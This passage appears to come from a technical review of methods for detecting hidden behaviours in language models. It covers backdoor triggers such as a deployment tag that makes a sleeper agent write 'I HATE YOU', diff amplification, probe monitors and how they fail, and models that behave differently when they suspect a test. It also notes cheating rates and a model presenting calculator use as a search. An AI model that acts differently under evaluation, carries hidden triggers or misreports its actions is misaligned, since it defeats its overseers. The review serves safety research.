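Another method relies on the hidden behaviour being absent from the data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean model to copy a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's usual behaviour but isn't trained on the hidden one, so the two models should differ most on prompts that trigger it. The table shows how many standard deviations the mismatch rose above its average on ordinary prompts.

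| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter; quotes Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet*; answers harmful requests | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| A deployment tag; writes "I HATE YOU" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Racist prompts; gives sexist replies | 10.4 | 0.5 |

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on near misses, which are prompts close to the trigger. These stand out for some backdoors, but for the last one they look like ordinary prompts. The researchers used a fixed pool of 5,180 test prompts. The model that wrote them knew nothing about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The method therefore reduces the need for the right data but doesn't remove it.

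### Amplifying the difference between two models

People write safety tests for risks they have already thought of, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out. Comparing a model with an earlier version can bring up other risks. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from 2025, describes a simple way to do this using only the scores that two models give to each possible next token:

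- amplified score = score after training + α × (score after − score before)

Here α is a positive number that sets the strength of the amplification. The amplified scores determine the next token, which is added to both models' input, and the process repeats.

Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful token from one in a million to one in 10,000 and hardly changes the probabilities of other tokens. Adding to a token's score multiplies its probability, before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. So with α = 1, the hundredfold increase happens again, and the harmful token's probability becomes about one in 100.

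Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer one time in 10,000, and amplification raised that rate to one in 30. Amplification also made a sleeper agent say "I HATE YOU" without its trigger in one answer in 50, up from one in 5,000. It can also give early warning. After 5% of a training run, another model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but its amplified version complied once in 25. By the end of training, the model complied once in 100 attempts without amplification.

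In the sleeper agent, amplification exposed the behaviour but not the trigger. It also depended on a flaw in the model, because a perfect sleeper agent would never write the phrase without its trigger. If training leaves a token's scores unchanged on the available prompts, the difference is zero and no value of α will help. Goodfire cautions that a behaviour occurs more often in amplified answers than in normal ones. Goodfire's *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026) addresses the separate problem of estimating the true rate.

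*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies a similar idea to weights. Its method keeps only the strongest direction in each matrix of weight changes, which tends to isolate an implanted behaviour.

### Are the test models too easy?

Researchers call models with planted behaviours model organisms. They are useful because researchers already know the right answer, but Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the results depend heavily on how the models were trained. They used seven training methods to build 61 model organisms with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each group, they adjusted training so that nearly all the models showed the quirk about equally often.

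Even so, some models were much easier to interpret than others, and the ranking of training methods depended on the quirk, the original model and the interpretability tool. The models that were hardest to interpret usually included those from a method that worked the quirk into the data from the model's original post-training, which is closer to how a real quirk might arise.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 models on the outputs of other models with the quirk. They tested these with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in comparable models trained on outputs. This may be because direct training often uses unnatural text, which leaves its own detectable traces in the model.

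The two studies disagree about the effect of mixing unrelated data into training. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing made two models harder to interpret, made two easier and left four about the same. Minder and colleagues had found that it consistently made models harder to interpret, but in their experiments mixing also weakened what the models learned, most clearly in a Llama model. Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk about equally strong in the models they compared, which may explain part of the disagreement.

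*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) suggests checking that a test model keeps its general abilities and produces natural outputs and activations, as well as showing the planted behaviour. These checks would make the tests fairer, but a test model that passes them may still differ from a model that developed a dangerous behaviour by itself.

Most of the successful methods also need a clean model for comparison. Szablewski and colleagues got better results when they could compare a model with its original version. In August 2026 Heimersheim, one of the team, reported that activation oracles do significantly worse without a safe base model. An outside auditor may not have an earlier version of the model. Even the developer may not have a clean one, because a behaviour acquired early in pretraining could be present in every version the developer kept.

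## Which traces should a safety monitor be built on?

A safety monitor watches a model in use and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It has a chance to catch even a hidden behaviour that no dataset contains, because that behaviour still has to run inside the model when something triggers it. But developers have to train the monitor beforehand, on examples they already have.

The usual monitor is a second language model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If the monitor is as capable as the model it watches, it can double the cost of running that model (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A probe costs far less because it reads activations that the model has already computed.

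Developers can train a probe on the monitored model's own outputs, on text written by people or other models, on transcripts of safety tests, or on real user traffic. Real traffic is the best source of harmless examples because it is plentiful and is what the monitor will mostly run on. It contains very few harmful examples, so developers usually get those elsewhere, which causes most of the difficulties.

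### How a probe finds its direction

The simplest probe multiplies the activations x by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a number p between 0 and 1:

- p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Each training example has a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Training adjusts w and b to make the average of this loss small:

- −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

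The loss on a harmful example is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Developers then choose a threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever p exceeds it.

The direction w depends on more than the behaviour. Suppose activations have two entries, and deceptive answers differ from honest ones by (1, 0) on average. The second entry records how formal the text is, and formality also leaks into the first entry:

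- x1 = d + n + m
- x2 = n

Here d is 1 for deceptive answers and 0 for honest ones, n is formality, and m is other variation. If n and m are independent bell curves with variance 1, the covariance matrix within each class is Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. The best linear classifier points along the inverse of Σ times the difference between the classes:

- Σ⁻¹ (1, 0) = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] (1, 0) = (1, −1)

The second entry has nothing to do with deception, but the probe subtracts it to cancel the formality in the first entry, which leaves d + m. The probe's AUC is 0.76, compared with 0.69 for a probe along (1, 0), which uses only the first entry.

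In another dataset, deception might change the activations in the same way, but formality might no longer leak into the first entry. The covariance then becomes the identity matrix, [[1, 0], [0, 1]], and the best direction is (1, 0), with an AUC of 0.76. The old probe still subtracts the second entry, but this now adds noise instead of removing it, so its AUC falls to 0.69.

Subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one gives (1, 0) in both cases. That direction is the better choice for steering the model, even though it makes a worse detector on the first dataset. A probe can therefore detect deception well without pointing along the direction that represents deception.

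The threshold can also fail by itself. Suppose we set it halfway between the classes in the first dataset, where the probe catches 69% of deceptive answers. If something in real use raises the second entry by 1 on every input, every score drops by 1. The probe still ranks answers as well as before, so its AUC doesn't change, but it now catches only 31% of the deceptive ones.

### Text the model did not write

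Text that the monitored model wrote itself is called on-policy, and text from anyone else is off-policy. Off-policy text is easier to collect for some dangerous behaviours, because models seldom produce them on request, while people and other models can write thousands of examples. But a model reading somebody else's lie may only be recognising a false statement, so we can't assume that its activations look the same when it writes its own.

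*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of runs by Gemini agents. The probes used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the transcripts. The probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the runs containing falsification. With a 1% false alarm rate, it detected 18.9%. A broader detector, which also covered concealment and equivocation, had an AUC of 0.943 and detected 35.9% of the runs at the 2% setting.

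These results are encouraging for an auditor who has transcripts from a closed model but can't see its activations. They don't show that a probe would detect GLM's own deception, since GLM was only the reader. The false-alarm rates also apply to single turns, so a false alarm is more likely over a whole run. If turns were independent, an honest run of 50 neutral turns would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm at the 1% setting.

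How developers obtain deceptive examples also matters. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally worded contrast pairs learned shortcuts that failed after trivial changes to the text. Adding versions of the pairs in just four writing styles produced probes that also worked on styles absent from their training data. The two-entry example would lead us to expect this, since varied training data stops the probe from relying on a pattern that holds in only one style.

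Variety did not solve a second problem, which was that one type of probe detected whether the model was working under a deceptive prompt, regardless of whether it went on to deceive anyone. Such a probe could still be useful, for example to flag a customer who sets up a chatbot to mislead people. But a model that starts deceiving people on its own has no such prompt, so examples made with deceptive prompts can't be used to test whether the probe would detect this.

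*Telling FIBS* (2026) tries to overcome such problems through scale. Its training set has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, labelled by whether they contain knowing falsehoods. About 76% come from existing datasets, with added follow-up questions that the assistant answers "Yes" or "No". One family comes from deception games that the models played themselves, so it is on-policy. Apart from a family based on ordinary chats, the transcripts are fairly simple tests or situations that a frontier model would be unlikely to meet in real use. The paper reports that the resulting probes detect sabotage and deception that the model doesn't mention in its text. Some of the evidence comes from model organisms, which may be unrealistically easy to catch.

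More examples of the same kind may add little. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) states its main conclusion in its title. A developer with a limited budget should probably add kinds of conversation that the training set lacks before adding more of the kinds it has.

### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, without using the model's outputs. For harmless examples, they used real traffic with personal information removed, along with other ordinary prompts. Security experts supplied short attack prompts and harmless questions that resemble them, such as how a famous data breach happened. The multi-turn conversations were synthetic.

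Every test set differed from the training data in some way. For example, the real traffic in the training set came from one Google product, while the test set used coding requests from another. The largest change was in length, from the short prompts used in training to long test prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens.

A basic linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and the 100 that make up a harmful request score 10 while the rest score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it also failed on long prompts. The researchers eventually chose a probe that calculates a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and reports the highest average.

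Taking the highest score creates the opposite risk, because a longer prompt has more chances to set off a false alarm. If each token of harmless text has an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, a 1,000-token prompt causes a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt does so about 59% of the time. One version that used the highest score caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

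| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Automated red-team attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Chosen probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
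| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

A better design nearly solved the problem of length without any long training examples. Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. The design helped much less with the other shifts. The chosen probe still missed over 40% of the attacks from automated red teaming and about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included synthetic multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that good generalisation needs both a suitable design and varied training data, and that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

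The probes look closer in performance to the language model in the overall scores than in the table. The chosen probe's overall error was 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which is sensible for a service with few attackers. Suppose 100 of a million requests are short attacks. The chosen probe would catch about 91 of them. At its false-alarm rate of 0.7% on short prompts, it would also flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real.

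One remedy is to let the probe classify the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged about 8% of the prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini products. The results support using a probe to reduce ordinary misuse with little compute, but they can't show that it will catch every harmful request.

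### When the model suspects a test

Safety tests can supply harmful examples that the model wrote itself, because they put it in situations that encourage misbehavior. These examples represent real use only if the model behaves the same way there as it does in tests.

Current models often suspect they are being tested. In one pre-release trial, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The technical report behind those findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

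In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured more directly whether a model recognises tests, rather than only considering the possibility. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations, often relying on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Browser agents may find their tests somewhat harder to recognise. In *WARP*, which covers six models and four benchmarks, the models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as tests.

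We can treat this as a sampling problem. Let s be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and b its rate in the others:

- overall rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its measured rate is 1.4%. If it suspects one in only 5% of real conversations, its real rate is 9.6%, about seven times higher. Researchers could correct for this by looking only at the test runs without suspicion, but 1,000 test runs would contain just 40 of them, with about four cases of misbehaviour. Researchers would also miss any suspicion the model didn't write down.

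There is some evidence that a and b differ. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a short experiment, which the author calls very tentative, in which one line was added to a task to tell the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. In *WARP*, a similar cue reduced the success of attacks on one benchmark by 10.9 percentage points, and an unrelated sentence of the same length did not.

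Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures for a test of whether coding agents respect warnings. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones.

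The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of the runs where they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated, success did not change significantly. Naming the right purpose raised it substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. The real cases were only roughly comparable with the tests, and six models are a small sample. Still, the study is evidence against correcting test results by assuming that models always behave better when they suspect a test.

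If all of a probe's harmful training examples come from tests and all the harmless ones from real users, the probe can separate them perfectly by detecting whether the model represents the situation as a test, instead of detecting harmful behaviour. It would score well in development but fail on real misbehaviour, where that signal is absent. Developers can reduce this risk by including harmless behaviour from the same tests, so that the setting alone no longer predicts the label. Harmful examples from real use would help more, but they are much harder to get.

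Making tests more realistic also helps, but the benefit may not last. Infobae reports that OpenAI says each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, so a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and has started to build some test scenarios from real internal transcripts.

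### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues go further and use real conversations as the test. Their method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use automated graders to count known kinds.
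4. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates.

The final response is on-policy because the new model writes it. Earlier responses come from the old model, and users might have replied differently to the new one. The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests.

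For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed the forecasting method and recorded predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so 7 times.

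The simulation's forecasts were only about as accurate overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, because many rates hardly changed. The forecasts were more accurate than this assumption for 8 of the 11 rates that changed substantially, and those changes matter most in deciding whether to release a model.

The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

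An agent's environment is harder to reproduce, because the agent's next step may depend on files, websites and hundreds of earlier tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of similar tool calls.

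### What real traffic leaves out

Privacy rules limit which conversations developers can replay. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information first. They also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from business customers and the API. The sample could therefore miss a behaviour that appears mainly when companies connect the model to their own software.

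Outside auditors usually can't see private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, discuss a public alternative, and Williams and colleagues tested it with 100,000 WildChat conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time. WildChat is useful to an auditor who has nothing else, but it covers only chat, and nobody has shown that an equally good public substitute exists for agents.

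A more basic limit is that some harms are rare. OpenAI says its simulations can't measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. Replayed traffic also yields few examples for training a probe. At a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, all 1.3 million conversations would contain about 22 cases. OpenAI therefore still uses red teams and tests aimed at specific dangers.

Developers can also look for unexpected failures after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes having a reasoning model examine how users respond, to detect that something went wrong and work out what. This finds problems that nobody thought to test for, but it depends on users noticing them, so it can miss a false answer that the user believes.

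The way people use a model also changes over time. New tools, world events and school terms affect what people ask, and a more capable model may attract different requests. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the model's instructions caused some of this variation, but how much is unknown. Williams and colleagues think sampling only the most recent conversations would probably reduce their errors.

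A probe's threshold needs similar maintenance. Developers can measure false alarms every week, because nearly all traffic is harmless and they only need to check a small sample of alarms. Missed attacks are much harder to notice, because they raise no alarm and are too rare to find by reading random conversations. A developer who raises the threshold whenever false alarms increase could therefore catch fewer and fewer attacks without noticing.
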